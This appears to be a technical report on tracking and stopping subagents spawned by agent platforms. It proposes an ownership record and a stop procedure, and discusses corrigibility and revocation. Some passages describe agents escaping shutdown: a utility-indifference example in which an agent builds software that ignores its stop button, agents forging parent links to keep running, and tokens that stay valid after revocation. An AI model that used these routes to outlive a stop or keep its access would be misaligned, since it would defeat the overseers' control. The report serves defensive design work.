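The default restart policy in Kubernetes is `Always`. If a developer sets the timer but forgets to change the restart policy, an agent can finish its task, exit and restart, and its sandbox will use resources until someone deletes it by hand. Agent Sandbox calls such sandboxes "zombie sandboxes". It recommends `Never` for one-off tasks, and `OnFailure` with a shutdown time for coding agents and other long-running programs. The shutdown time works under all three policies.

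The guide includes two example programs that check whether a sandbox is gone. The Python version tries to run a command in the expired sandbox and treats any error as proof that it is gone. The Go version checks whether the sandbox's entry still exists in Kubernetes because, according to a comment in the code, a command can fail for unrelated reasons. An agent platform that treated a failed message as proof that a subagent had stopped would have the same flaw as the Python version.

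A Sandbox is a Kubernetes object, so it can have owner references. An orchestrator running in one sandbox could create a sandbox for each subagent and list its own sandbox as the owner. Deleting the orchestrator's sandbox would then delete the subagents' sandboxes. The guide's examples do not set this up.

### Children that change parents

Agent Sandbox does support a form of adoption. Because starting a container takes time, an administrator can keep a pool of running sandboxes. When a user creates a SandboxClaim, the claim adopts a sandbox from the pool, as Agent Sandbox's *Overview* shows. The agent's environment therefore exists before the user requests it, and a record of only its creator would identify the pool rather than the user.

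In Claude Code, a finished subagent can start reporting to a different agent. Suppose subagent A launches B, and B finishes. If another subagent, C, later messages B in an interactive session, B resumes and reports to C, which waits for the result. The exception is when a subagent messages an agent it already reports to. If B messages A after A has finished, A resumes but does not start reporting to B. Without this exception, the two could wait for each other, like Kubernetes objects that own each other.

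OpenClaw separates control of a subagent from delivery of its results. The results can go to a different session, but the subagent still counts towards the limits of the session that launched it. In Claude Code, the session that starts a team leads it until the end, and the user can't make a teammate the lead. If the lead's process ends, so does the work of any teammates running inside it. Claude Code doesn't let those teammates launch background subagents, because these would also end with the lead's process.

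### The platforms compared

The table shows how each system links children to parents and how it uses that link. In Agent Sandbox, the child is a sandbox and the parent is the claim that uses it.

| System | Location of the link | Who chooses the policy, and when | Events that stop the child | Confirmation | New parent possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | The Gateway's database | OpenClaw sets the rule; the user or program chooses the scope of each stop | An explicit stop or a reset, but not the parent's completion or timeout | Counts of stopped and failed subagents | Only for the delivery of results |
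| Claude Code subagents | Files in the session's folder | The user, when leaving the session | A stop by the user or Claude, or the end of the session unless the user moves it to the background | A notice to Claude when a background subagent ends | Yes, an agent that resumes a subagent can receive its results |
| Claude Code teams | A file that Claude Code deletes when the session ends | The teammate, on receiving a request; the user can override it for teammates in the lead's process | An accepted request, a stop by the user or, for teammates in the lead's process, the end of that process | The teammate's reply | No |
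| Claude Code background sessions | The supervisor's list and a file for each session | The user, in advance through settings or when stopping the supervisor | A stop, a deletion, a computer shutdown or a stop of the supervisor without `--keep-workers` | The session's status on screen | Yes, a new supervisor can take over |
| Cloudflare Agents SDK | The parent's database and the child's `parentPath` | The developer, when launching each run | An abort, deletion, cancellation or time limit | A callback after a cancellation; none after an abort or deletion | No, but a restarted parent can reconnect |
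| Temporal | Temporal's server | The developer, when starting each child | Any closing of the parent, unless the policy is Abandon | Optional when a running parent cancels a child | No |
| Agent Sandbox | Kubernetes objects | The creator of the sandbox or claim, who can also change it later | A deletion, the shutdown time or the timer after the work finishes | The entry disappears from Kubernetes | Yes, a claim can adopt a sandbox from a pool |

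## An ownership record for spawned agents

An agent platform could keep a record for each agent it runs, much as Kubernetes keeps an entry for each Pod. The record and stop procedure below were designed for this report and are not an existing product or standard. They combine ideas from Kubernetes, current agent platforms, and recent research on withdrawing an agent's permissions.

The platform stores the records in a database that agents can't edit. To launch a subagent, an orchestrator sends a request to the platform, which writes the record and then starts the subagent.

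### What the record contains

| Field | Content | Use during a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Run ID | An identifier for this run alone, never reused | Keeps the stop from hitting a newer agent with the same name |
| Parent links | The run ID of the agent that launched this one, and of any other agent that shares it; each link is active or ended | Lead from an orchestrator to everything beneath it |
| Authorised by | The person or organisation at the top of the tree | Gives every survivor someone to answer for it |
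| Manager | The one agent or person that may direct or restart this run | Prevents conflicting instructions |
| Policy | Stop, clean up and stop, or continue when the parent stops | Separates leftovers from agents that someone meant to keep |
| Deadline | A time at which the platform stops the run in any case | Catches agents that an earlier stop missed |
| State | Starting, running, stopping, stopped or unknown | Shows how far a launch or a stop has got |
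| Handles | The run's processes, credentials, remote jobs and scheduled tasks | Show what to shut down and check |

In background deletion, Kubernetes can lose the link between a Deployment and its Pods. To avoid this, the agent platform keeps a stopped agent's record until it confirms that all of that agent's descendants have stopped. When an agent moves to a new parent, the platform marks the old parent link as ended rather than erasing it, so people can still find out who launched the agent. The platform refuses any new link that would make an agent its own ancestor.

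If an old record doesn't identify a subagent's owner, OpenClaw leaves the owner blank, which is safer than guessing it from the current default settings or from the agent that made the request.

The orchestrator proposes each subagent's policy at launch, as a parent does in Temporal. A faulty orchestrator could therefore ask for all its subagents to continue without it. The platform should accept "continue" only if the person who authorised the work approves it and the record has a deadline and a named successor. The person who authorised the work also needs a way to override the policy and stop everything.

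Handles are the hardest field to keep complete. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists many things that can outlast an agent, including delegated credentials, queued messages, timers, webhooks and reservations with outside providers. In one example, an agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation. Even after the platform successfully cancels the task and revokes the agent's credential, and the agent's process exits, a worker elsewhere can still pick up the message and act on the reservation.

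Pending results need handles too. In OpenClaw, delivering a subagent's result can start a new turn for the agent waiting for it. A stop also cancels these pending turns, because a delivery retry could otherwise restart the work under a new run ID.

To revoke an agent's credentials, the platform needs something that the issuer will accept. Many online services use OAuth, a standard in which a program presents a token, a string that shows what the program may do. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) requires a program revoking a token to send the token itself, which must have been issued to that program. A platform that stored only a description of an agent's token couldn't revoke it this way. The platform would have to obtain tokens in its own name, store them securely and put a pointer to each one in the record.

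Each run should also have its own identity with outside services. On AWS, Amazon's cloud, several programs can use the same role, which is a named set of permissions. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* warns that denying all permissions to a role disrupts all its users, and explains how to block a single session instead. If several agents shared one session, the platform couldn't cut off one without cutting off the others.

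The platform can record only what it detects. If an agent uses a shell command to add a task to a machine's schedule, the record will have no handle for that task unless the platform monitors the schedule or blocks direct changes to it.

### Writing the record before the agent starts

A platform can't update its database and start a process on another machine in a single step, so it is safer to write the agent's record before starting the agent. A crash between the two steps then leaves at worst a record with no agent, which uses almost no resources and is easy to find. If the platform started the agent first, a crash could leave it running unrecorded, and a later stop would miss it.

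A launch has four steps:

1. The platform checks that none of the new agent's ancestors is stopping and writes the record with the state "starting". It does both in one database transaction, so no other change can come between them.
2. It sends a machine an order to start the agent. The order contains the run ID and expires after, say, 30 seconds.
3. The machine labels a new container with the run ID and starts the agent in it.
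4. The machine reports the container's identifier. The platform adds it to the handles and changes the state to "running".

Suppose the platform crashes after step 1 and restarts ten minutes later. It finds a record that still has the state "starting". The order may never have left, or the agent may have been running for ten minutes, and the database alone can't show which. The platform therefore asks the machine whether it has a container with that run ID:

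- If the container exists, the platform adds the missing handle. It then lets the agent continue, or stops it if an ancestor is stopping.
- If there is no container and the order has expired, the platform records that the agent never started. Before the expiry time it has to wait, because a delayed order could still start the agent.
- If the machine doesn't answer, the platform changes the state to "unknown" and does not launch a replacement, since two copies might then do the same work.

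The outcome of the database write can also be uncertain, for example if the connection fails before the reply arrives. OpenClaw then reports an error and blocks the affected work until recovery has read what the database contains.

Remote jobs need the same order. Before an agent rents a server, the platform adds a handle with an identifier it chooses and includes that identifier in the request to the provider. After a crash, the platform can use the identifier to look up the server if the provider allows this. Otherwise, the handle stays "unknown" until somebody checks the account with the provider.

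### The stop procedure

When a user stops an orchestrator, the platform goes through these steps:

1. **Mark the orchestrator as stopping.** In the same transaction, the platform ends the orchestrator's links to any agents that will continue and gives those agents a new manager.
2. **Refuse new launches anywhere beneath it.** The platform also refuses new credentials, remote jobs and scheduled tasks.
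3. **Suspend credentials.** An agent may keep a limited credential for cleaning up.
4. **Signal the agents.** Each one gets a notice to finish. Unlike a teammate in Claude Code, it can't refuse.
5. **Wait for a fixed time.** Thirty seconds, the Kubernetes default for Pods, would be a reasonable start.
6. **Kill what remains.** The platform kills whole containers, so that helper processes stop too.
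7. **Check each handle.** The platform asks each machine, credential issuer and remote service for the current state, and cancels any jobs or scheduled tasks that are still open.
8. **Report the result.** The report lists what has stopped, what is still running and what the platform couldn't confirm.

If the platform crashes partway through, it finds the "stopping" mark after it restarts and repeats the steps, so each step must be safe to repeat.

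The first two steps prevent the platform from missing a new agent in the way the Kubernetes garbage collector can miss a newly created Pod. Launches and stops go through the same database, which handles them one at a time. If the launch comes first, the new agent's record already exists when the platform lists the agents to stop, and if the launch comes second, the platform refuses it.

Refusing new launches and credentials doesn't stop work that an agent has already scheduled. Zhu and Wang tested this with a worker process that had an action ready when the controller cancelled it. The action still took effect in the two runs that relied on cancellation alone, and in a third where the controller had also blocked new permissions. It failed only when the receiving system had its own block. That block also held after a restart and against a process that had started before the shutdown. The actions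 were simulated records on one computer, so the test supports the order of the steps but doesn't show how real services behave.

Some remote services can't promise to stop a job. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls in several agent systems. A2A, a protocol through which agents hand tasks to one another, lets an operator cancel tasks only one at a time, and success is "not guaranteed". In MCP, the recipient of a cancellation may ignore it. CrewAI, a toolkit for building groups of agents, has time and iteration limits but no stop command. So in step 7, the platform should check the job's status rather than rely on the reply to its cancellation request.

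Zhu and Wang allow three verdicts at the end of a shutdown: nothing can still act on the old permission, something still can, or the evidence is insufficient. When the evidence is insufficient, running out of time or retries never justifies concluding that nothing can still act. An agent platform should apply the same rule to its stop button and keep any handle that doesn't respond marked "unknown".

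### Why a stopped agent's access can persist

Killing an agent doesn't invalidate its tokens. A remote job may have a copy, or the agent may have written one to a file.

A token's type determines how quickly it can stop working. Some tokens are only references, so the service receiving one must check with the issuer to find out what it permits. Once the issuer revokes the token, the next request fails. Other tokens are self-contained. The service can check these without contacting the issuer, so it may still accept them after revocation, until they expire. Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest giving self-contained tokens short lifetimes or adding communication between the issuer and the service.

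On Google Cloud, programs often act through service accounts, whose access tokens nobody can revoke. The tokens last up to 60 minutes by default, or up to 12 hours if an administrator has allowed it. An administrator can block the tokens by disabling the account or adding a policy that denies the account access. Google advises waiting at least 60 minutes before enabling the account again, so that the old token expires first.

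Microsoft describes a similar delay for user accounts. After an administrator revokes a user's access, applications that use access tokens may continue to admit the user until the token expires, which by default happens after an hour. Microsoft's identity service, Entra, also can't directly revoke a session token that an application issued. The same delays would probably apply to agents that act through a user's account.

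Some Microsoft services, including Exchange Online and Teams, receive revocation notices directly. Microsoft aims for a nearly immediate response but says it can take up to 15 minutes. Because these services no longer depend on expiry, their tokens can last up to 28 hours. If a notice never arrived, such a token could presumably remain usable much longer than an ordinary one.

Revoking old credentials is not enough if the agent can obtain new ones. AWS lets an administrator deny all of a role's sessions that began before a given time, but this does not block a program that assumes the role again afterwards. The stop procedure therefore blocks new credentials in step 2, before it suspends the existing ones in step 3.

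A success message from the issuer can also mislead the platform. An OAuth server that follows the 2013 standard sends the same success code whether it revokes a token or receives an invalid one. If the platform had stored the wrong string, it would get that code while the agent's real token still worked. Under *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft standard for revoking all of a user's tokens at once, a success reply means only that revocation has begun. The server may send a second notice when it has finished, but it doesn't have to.

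Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, showed that a receiver can report a revocation as successful when it hasn't taken effect. They set up eight gateways, programs that check an agent's permission before passing on its requests, and two receivers that each sent revocations to four of the gateways. They then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still stored the revocation and reported success, but its four gateways let through all 112 requests assigned to them (out of 225 in total). The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in a repeat on a second set of machines.

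The proportion is about half because of how the researchers divided the requests, so it does not estimate how often revocation fails. They also tested a live agent that could choose its next action after each reply. With the fault in place, 344 of its requests got through after the revocation, and 145 of them changed files or databases. Without the fault, the gateways refused all 31 of its later requests. The researchers count a revocation as complete only when every known gateway has confirmed that it is enforcing the change and separate checks find no further effects during a set period. Step 7 should use the same test wherever agents work through gateways.

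### Suspending credentials early or late

An agent may need its credentials to clean up after itself. A coding agent that has rented a test server needs permission to return it, and an agent halfway through a database change may have to undo the first half. If the platform suspends their credentials before sending the termination signal, neither agent can clean up. If it waits until they have exited, they can keep making other changes during the grace period.

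Kubernetes is slow to suspend a deleted Pod's access. Its *Managing Service Accounts* page explains that a Pod's token can be tied to the Pod's UID, so a new Pod with the same name can't use it. The API server starts rejecting the token 60 seconds after the Pod's deletion timestamp, or as soon as the Pod's entry is gone. However, a service that checks the token without asking the API server will accept it until it expires, by default after an hour. An agent platform could tie credentials to run IDs in the same way, but outside services that check tokens on their own would still accept them until they expired.

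The right choice depends on why the user is stopping the orchestrator. If the user has changed their mind, late suspension is usually better because the agents can clean up first. If an attacker may have taken control of the orchestrator, the platform should suspend all the agents immediately and do the cleanup itself, using its own credentials and the handles in the record. Some work will be lost, since a handle identifies a rented server but doesn't include instructions for finishing a half-made change.

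A middle course is to reduce what the agents may do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes this for cases where ending an agent's authority would cause a significant loss, on terms the parties have agreed in advance. In the stop procedure, the platform would suspend the coder's ordinary credentials in step 3 but leave it one credential that can be used only to return the server. That credential would end when the platform kills the remaining agents in step 6.

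*Law at the Speed of AI* also argues that revocation need not depend on an agent's cooperation, because it invalidates every credential derived from the original, including those of subagents. That may settle the legal position, but a service that accepts self-contained tokens may keep accepting them until they expire. Narrowing permissions has the same limitation. Both work better if agents never hold the outside service's token and send requests through a gateway that checks their run ID each time.

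### An orchestrator with four children

Suppose an engineer starts an orchestrator in the evening to prepare a software release. It has four children:

- A **researcher** looks for known faults in the libraries that the release uses.
- A **coder** fixes bugs on a rented test server. At the moment of the stop, it is launching a **test runner**.
- A **data job** prepares customer statistics for this orchestrator and for a second one, which a colleague started.
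- A **monitor** watches the company's website overnight. The engineer wants it to run until 07:00 whatever happens to the orchestrator.

If Kubernetes treated these agents as ordinary objects with owner references, the three kinds of deletion would have these results:

| | Background | Foreground | Orphaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Its entry disappears first | Its entry disappears last | Its entry disappears |
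| Researcher | Deleted | Deleted | Continues without an owner |
| Coder | Deleted | Deleted | Continues without an owner |
| Test runner | Deleted after the coder | Normally deleted before the coder | Continues, owned by the coder |
| Data job | Continues, owned by the second orchestrator | Continues, owned by the second orchestrator | Continues, owned by the second orchestrator |
| Monitor | Deleted | Deleted | Continues without an owner |

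None of the three deletion modes gives the engineer the intended result. Background and foreground deletion remove the monitor, while orphaning keeps it but also keeps the researcher and the coder. To keep only the monitor, someone would have to remove its owner reference before deleting the orchestrator. In foreground mode, the garbage collector might also miss the new test runner and remove the orchestrator first.

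After an orphaning deletion, nobody is responsible for the researcher, the coder or the monitor unless another manager adopts them. The data job still has an owner after a deletion in any of the three modes, but it loses its manager if that was the first orchestrator.

With the proposed record, the engineer can still choose among the three modes. In background mode, the engineer doesn't wait for the result, but the platform keeps the orchestrator's record until the cleanup is finished because it needs the handles in that record. In foreground mode, the engineer waits for the final report. In both modes, the monitor keeps running because its policy is "continue". Under orphaning, the researcher and the coder also keep running, and the engineer who authorised them becomes their manager. The coder still manages the test runner.

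The data job has two active parent links. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a rule for such cases. Let G be the graph of who authorised whom, e the link to remove, and reach(G) the set of agents that a chain of valid links connects to a trusted starting point, which here is the engineer or the colleague. The agents that should lose their authority are

reach(G) − reach(G − e)

Removing the first orchestrator's link leaves the data job connected to the colleague through the second, so the job isn't in this set. A cascade that stopped everything beneath the first orchestrator would stop the data job by mistake. The researchers ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, another toolkit for building agents, and found shared agents in 13. They chose the workflows themselves, so the result doesn't show how common sharing is in practice.

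If the engineer and the colleague stop both orchestrators at the same moment, the platform has to consider the two links together. If it handled each removal separately, the data job would still be connected through the other orchestrator, and the platform would never stop it. The platform can avoid this by treating any orchestrator marked as stopping as already gone.

The rule also assumes that either orchestrator's permission is enough. If the data job needs files that only the first orchestrator may read, it can't continue without access to those files. Even when the second orchestrator's permission is enough, Zhu and Wang would require the job to switch to that permission explicitly, for the same remaining work and with no wider powers. Otherwise, the job might keep using the first orchestrator's authority.

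The following timeline shows a foreground stop with the proposed record. The times are illustrative.

| Time from the stop | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.2 s | The coder requests a test runner. The platform writes the test runner's record and sends the order to start it. |
| 0 s | The engineer presses Stop. The platform marks the orchestrator as stopping and ends its links to the data job and the monitor. The second orchestrator becomes the data job's manager, and the on-call engineer, the successor in the monitor's record, becomes the monitor's. |
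| 0.1 s | The test runner starts, but its machine hasn't yet reported the container's identifier. |
| 0.3 s | The platform suspends the ordinary credentials of the orchestrator, researcher, coder and test runner. The coder keeps one that can only return its server. |
| 0.5 s | The platform signals the first three. It has no handle for the test runner yet, but the record's state is "starting", so it asks the machine. |
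| 0.8 s | The machine reports the test runner's container, and the platform signals the test runner too. |
| 2 s | The test runner exits. The coder treats this as a failed test and asks for another test runner. The platform refuses. |
| 4 s | The orchestrator and the researcher exit. |
| 30 s | The coder is still running. The platform kills its container and withdraws its last credential. |
| 31 s | The platform checks the handles. The coder never returned its server, so the platform asks the provider to delete it. |
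| 40 s | The provider confirms that the server is gone. A remote search that the researcher started has accepted a cancellation but still shows as running. |
| 41 s | The platform reports the result to the engineer. |
| 41 min | The researcher's Google Cloud token expires. |

The report at 41 seconds lists four agents as stopped and two as continuing, with their new managers. It also shows the remote search as still running and the researcher's token as valid for about another 40 minutes. The platform could have blocked the token immediately by disabling the service account, but other agents in this example use the same account and would have lost access too.

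The monitor must have its own credentials from the start. When an OAuth server revokes the long-lived token that a program uses to get new access tokens, it should also invalidate the access tokens based on the same grant, if it can. A monitor whose access came from the orchestrator's grant could therefore keep running after the stop but lose access to the website's logs.

If the engineer suspected that an attacker had taken control of the orchestrator, the engineer would override the policy that keeps the monitor running and stop the monitor too, since the attacker might have written the monitor's instructions. The platform would end the first orchestrator's link to the data job as before, but it should also warn the colleague, who would have to decide whether to trust the job's results.

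## Should platforms be required to keep an ownership graph?

Taken together, a platform's records of its agents form an ownership graph, a stored record of which agent launched which. Some platforms, such as OpenClaw, already keep one by choice. The argument for requiring all of them to do so rests on five claims:

1. Anyone who may stop an orchestrator should also be able to stop the agents it launched.
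2. The orchestrator can't be relied on to stop them itself.
3. A lasting record outside the orchestrator lets the platform find them all.
4. The platform can make registration unavoidable.
5. Stopping subagents by default does less harm than leaving them running.

The argument for requiring platforms to keep an ownership graph is strong for agents that a platform starts on machines it controls, but weaker for agents launched through somebody else's service. Stopping child agents by default is easier to defend when their parent was stopped deliberately than when it crashed or finished normally.

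### Who may stop a subagent

A subagent usually works on authority that a user gave to its orchestrator. If the user withdraws that authority, the subagent normally has no other basis for continuing.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) makes a similar point. It defines a corrigible AI system as one that cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down, and that creates new agents only if they are corrigible too. Otherwise, the system could obey a shutdown command while the agents it had created kept running.

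In 2023, OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* applied the idea to agents built on language models. It proposed that the original user should be able to shut down every subagent gracefully. It left open how companies could ensure that agents launch only subagents that people can turn off.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, describes a case in which someone terminates a supervisor agent but its subagents keep running "invisibly and ungoverned". The report attributes this to gaps in how an organisation manages its agents' identities and lifecycles.

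The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns that operators can't always see when an agent launches subagents. According to CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, six agencies from five countries issued this guidance on 1 May. They recommend keeping a trusted registry of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent that isn't in it. They also recommend setting expiry timers on delegation and recording the chain of grants. A registry that included those chains would be close to an ownership graph.

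Shared subagents limit the first claim. In the earlier example, the engineer may stop the first orchestrator but not the data job that a colleague's orchestrator also uses. Conversely, Liu and colleagues require an agent to lose its authority once that authority has no valid source, even if the links cross several organisations.

Outsiders may also have the power to stop an orchestrator. OpenAI suggested that data centre operators could stop a harmful agent when its user can't or won't, and asked what restrictions would keep them from stopping harmless work. A cascade increases the damage from an unjustified stop, because it also stops subagents whose work the operator may know little about.

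### Why the orchestrator can't do it alone

A crashed orchestrator can't send stop messages. An orchestrator that is still running may be the reason for the stop, for example because an attacker has taken it over or because it keeps relaunching a failed task. Cleanup would then depend on the component that has failed.

Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which the orchestrator signals its subagents to stop when someone shuts it down. This works for an orderly stop but not for a crash. They also recommend a time limit on each agent's life and platform-wide ceilings on the number of subagents, their requests and the resources they use, neither of which depends on the orchestrator. The ceilings limit the damage orphaned agents can do but don't stop them.

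Even an orchestrator that works as designed may have no reason to keep its subagents stoppable. Soares and colleagues proved this for one kind of idealised agent, which always chooses the action with the highest expected score. Its designers want it to follow one scoring function, U_N, for normal work until someone presses a stop button, and then another, U_S, for shutting down properly. They also want it to have no reason to press the button itself or to prevent others from pressing it.

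A method called utility indifference adds a correction, f, to the shutdown score. For an action a that the agent takes before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, the combined score U is:

- U = U_N, if nobody presses the button
- U = U_S + f(a), if somebody does

The correction is the difference between two expected values:

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

This makes both outcomes equally valuable to the agent, so it gains nothing by influencing the shutdown button. But this also cancels any penalty for creating something that won't shut down.

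In the paper's example, the agent is writing control software for heavy machinery on a construction project. Suppose software that obeys the stop button scores 99 for normal work, while software that ignores it scores 100 because it is slightly quicker to write. Suppose also that U_S is 0 if all the machinery stops and −1,000,000 if it keeps moving.

| | Software that obeys the button | Software that ignores it |
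|---|---|---|
| Score if nobody presses the button | 99 | 100 |
| U_S if somebody does | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Correction f | 99 − 0 = 99 | 100 + 1,000,000 = 1,000,100 |
| Total if somebody presses the button | 99 | 100 |

The agent chooses the software that ignores the button, and a larger penalty would only produce a larger correction.

Today's language-model agents don't calculate explicit scores like these, so the theorem doesn't predict how they will behave. It also covers only one method. Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, had a version that avoids this failure but makes the agent act as if it held false beliefs. Still, the theorem shows that an agent can obey its own stop button perfectly and have no reason to give its subagents one. A platform that wants to be able to stop subagents has to arrange for that separately.

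### How often stops fail

There seems to be no published measurement of how often stopping an orchestrator leaves subagents running. Bug reports show that it happens, but they don't give the number of successful stops. Reid and colleagues note that data on agent failures is generally scarce. Public databases mostly record harms that have become public, and companies have little incentive to report the failures they catch internally.

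The closest evidence concerns single tool calls. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source agent toolkits by cancelling a run while a tool was working and checking whether the tool's action still took effect. In all six, it did under at least one set-up. The outcome depended on how the tool ran:

- On a separate worker thread, the tool finished its action in all five Python toolkits.
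- As asynchronous Python code, which regularly gives the system a chance to interrupt it, the tool stopped properly in the three toolkits where Khan tested this.
- In LangGraph.js, the one JavaScript toolkit, even an asynchronous tool finished its action.

When a tool exceeded its time limit, three toolkits reported a timeout, but the tool's action still took effect afterwards. CrewAI didn't report the timeout until the work was done. The OpenAI Agents SDK avoided the problem by not allowing time limits on tools it couldn't interrupt.

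Khan ran similar tests on Temporal. A tool that never contacted the server completed its action after the caller had seen the cancellation. The same tool stopped in time when it sent the server regular heartbeats, short messages that also let it learn of the cancellation.

These results show that software can report that work has stopped when it is still running. They don't give a failure rate for subagents, because the tests involved no subagents and Khan designed each one to expose a particular fault. Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures, two of them about cancellation, and treats that number as a lower bound.

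An ownership graph would make the problem easier to measure. A platform could count how many recorded subagents were still running a minute after each stop. The count would miss any subagents the platform had never recorded.

### Launches that the platform doesn't see

If a record remains after the orchestrator is gone, the platform can find every subagent listed in it, but making sure every subagent is listed is harder.

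An agent that can run shell commands can use one to start another agent without asking the platform. If the first agent is in a container, the second normally starts in the same container, and killing the container stops both. The platform has already recorded the container, so it doesn't need a separate record of the second agent to stop it. But coding agents often run directly on a user's own computer, outside any container. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) leaves open which organisations should respond to incidents involving agents that run on local computers. Requiring platforms to keep an ownership graph would probably achieve least for these agents.

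An agent with access to a cloud account can rent a machine and start another agent on it. Killing the first agent's container doesn't affect the rented machine. The platform can discourage such launches by giving credentials for the company's data and services only to registered agents, so that an unregistered one can't do much. For this reason, the Australian Signals Directorate advises denying access to any agent or cryptographic key that isn't in the registry.

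A registered agent might share its credentials with an unregistered subagent. The platform couldn't tell their requests apart, but revoking the credentials would cut off both. Revocation wouldn't stop a subagent that also has credentials from elsewhere, such as a personal key that a user left in a file. A platform can therefore enforce registration only for agents that need something it controls.

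Agents run by other companies are even harder to reach. Suppose a travel company's orchestrator asks an airline's agent to make a booking, and that agent launches subagents on the airline's servers. The travel company can request a cancellation but can't tell whether the subagents have stopped, because the airline's service could send the same reply either way. Zhu and Wang conclude that the travel company can't certify that the work has stopped if the service offers no reliable way to check its state, block further actions, let permissions expire or confirm that the work has ended.

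Honest reports from two companies can also be misleading when combined. The airline might report that its outgoing queue is empty just before it sends a task to a hotel, and the hotel might report that its incoming queue is empty just before the task arrives. Both reports are true, but together they miss the task in transit. To prevent this, Zhu and Wang require both companies to tie their reports to the same stop and account for every message between them.

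*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes identifiers that an agent would show to every service it uses. If an agent malfunctions, a service can revoke the agent's access, but the agent can still use new services. A shared identifier could let those services recognise the agent. The paper's example involves a single agent. To cover subagents, the identifier would also have to show which orchestrator they came from.

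A legal duty could require each company to record the agents it launches, pass on the identifier of the original task and accept stop requests that contain it. Liu and colleagues would also require each service to be able to check a revocation using signed evidence it already holds, which would help when the company that started the task is offline. If a service accepts no such duty, the platform can only report the result as unknown. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for multi-agent systems, similarly marks all descendants of a revoked agent as invalid and reports those it can't reach.

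### Forged and mistaken records

If agents could edit their own parent links, one could remove its link and keep running when its parent was stopped. Another could attach someone else's agent to an orchestrator that was about to stop, so that it would be stopped too. Kubernetes had a related problem, in which a false owner reference could delay the deletion of someone else's object.

The proposed record prevents this because only the platform can write the links. When an orchestrator requests a launch, the platform identifies the parent from the credentials used for the request and ignores anything the orchestrator claims about its identity. This requires each agent to have its own credentials, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving every agent unique keys or certificates. If an attacker launches agents with a stolen orchestrator key, the platform will record them under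 that orchestrator, so stopping the orchestrator later would also stop them.

Mistakes in the platform's own software are harder to rule out. In 2020, the Kubernetes garbage collector deleted a storage program on one cluster although its owner still existed. An agent platform can reduce this risk by stopping an agent only after an authorised request or at the agent's deadline, never just because its parent is missing. A damaged record might then leave an unwanted agent running until its deadline, but it wouldn't cause the platform to stop an agent that someone needs. This rule is safer than the Kubernetes one for work that is hard to replace, but cleanup after a crash is slower.

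### The sensitivity of a central record

An ownership graph shows who uses agents, when the agents run and which outside services they use. An attacker who could read the graph would learn where to find valuable credentials, and one who could send stop requests might be able to halt a company's work.

In 2023, OpenAI suggested keeping identifiers for agents optional in many situations, to limit surveillance, while letting services require them for financial transactions and access to private data. It also warned that operators who track the agents on their machines to stop harmful ones would have to protect users' privacy.

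A platform can stop an agent without knowing what the agent is working on. It needs the links, policies, deadlines and handles, but not the prompts, files or conversations. It can also store an account number instead of a person's name and restrict access to the handles. Deleting records soon after a stop would protect privacy further, but investigators might need them later to find out who launched a harmful agent. Keeping those records in a separate log with stricter access would be a reasonable compromise.

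The company that runs the agents can keep the graph itself. It wouldn't need a national register of all agents to stop its own, and such a register would be a more attractive target for attackers. Companies that host agents already have much of the graph's information, because they start the agents and bill for them. Keeping a graph adds more risk for tools that run entirely on a user's computer, though the graph could stay on that computer.

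### Which default does less harm

When a platform doesn't know whether anyone still wants a subagent, it risks either stopping useful work or leaving an unwanted agent running. Let p be the probability that someone wants the subagent, L the loss from stopping a wanted one, and H the harm from leaving an unwanted one running. Stopping has the lower expected cost when

p × L < (1 − p) × H, which is the same as p < H / (H + L)

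Suppose an unwanted subagent costs $5 an hour and runs for 12 hours before anyone notices, so H is $60. If restarting a wanted subagent would cost $20, the platform should stop the subagent unless the chance that someone wants it is above 75%. If the subagent has been working for days and repeating the work would cost $2,000, the threshold falls to about 3%, so one default can't suit every subagent. These figures are invented, and a subagent that keeps sending emails or changing records could do far more than $60 of harm.

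How the orchestrator ended also matters. A user who presses Stop probably wants the subagents to stop too, so p is low. An orchestrator that finishes normally may have left its subagents running on purpose. OpenClaw cancels subagents only when the user presses Stop. After a crash, the platform could pause the subagents while it tries to recover the orchestrator, and ask the user what to do if that fails.

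One mistaken stop could destroy many long jobs. A user who wants to stop one stuck agent might select the orchestrator by accident and lose the work of forty others. Platforms can make this less likely by showing how many agents will stop and how long each has been running. They can also reduce the loss by saving progress regularly, or by pausing the agents for a few minutes before killing them so the user can change their mind. For an especially valuable job, the orchestrator can request the policy "continue" at launch.

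Stopping an agent halfway through a task can itself cause harm. In an example from OpenAI, an agent is arranging a meeting for five people and has sent two invitations when someone shuts it down. OpenAI suggests that the agent prepare for a shutdown, for instance with a script that warns the two invitees that the meeting may not happen. Such preparation gets harder as tasks become more complex, and the cleanup might require another agent, which would also need an entry in the ownership graph.

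Sometimes it isn't clear what stopping an agent should mean. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that has begun to construct a building. Halting all the machinery immediately could endanger people nearby, while taking down everything it had built might keep parts of the agent active for days. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes systems for reversing agents' actions, such as mistaken payments. These would help with some half-finished work, but some actions, such as reading an email, can't be undone.

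These examples support a careful shutdown, but most don't support leaving subagents without an orchestrator. A subagent left alone may never finish its task either, if it depends on instructions that no longer come. Emergency work is an exception and needs a named successor. OpenAI points out that stopping a malfunctioning agent could do more harm than good if it is helping in a life-threatening situation.

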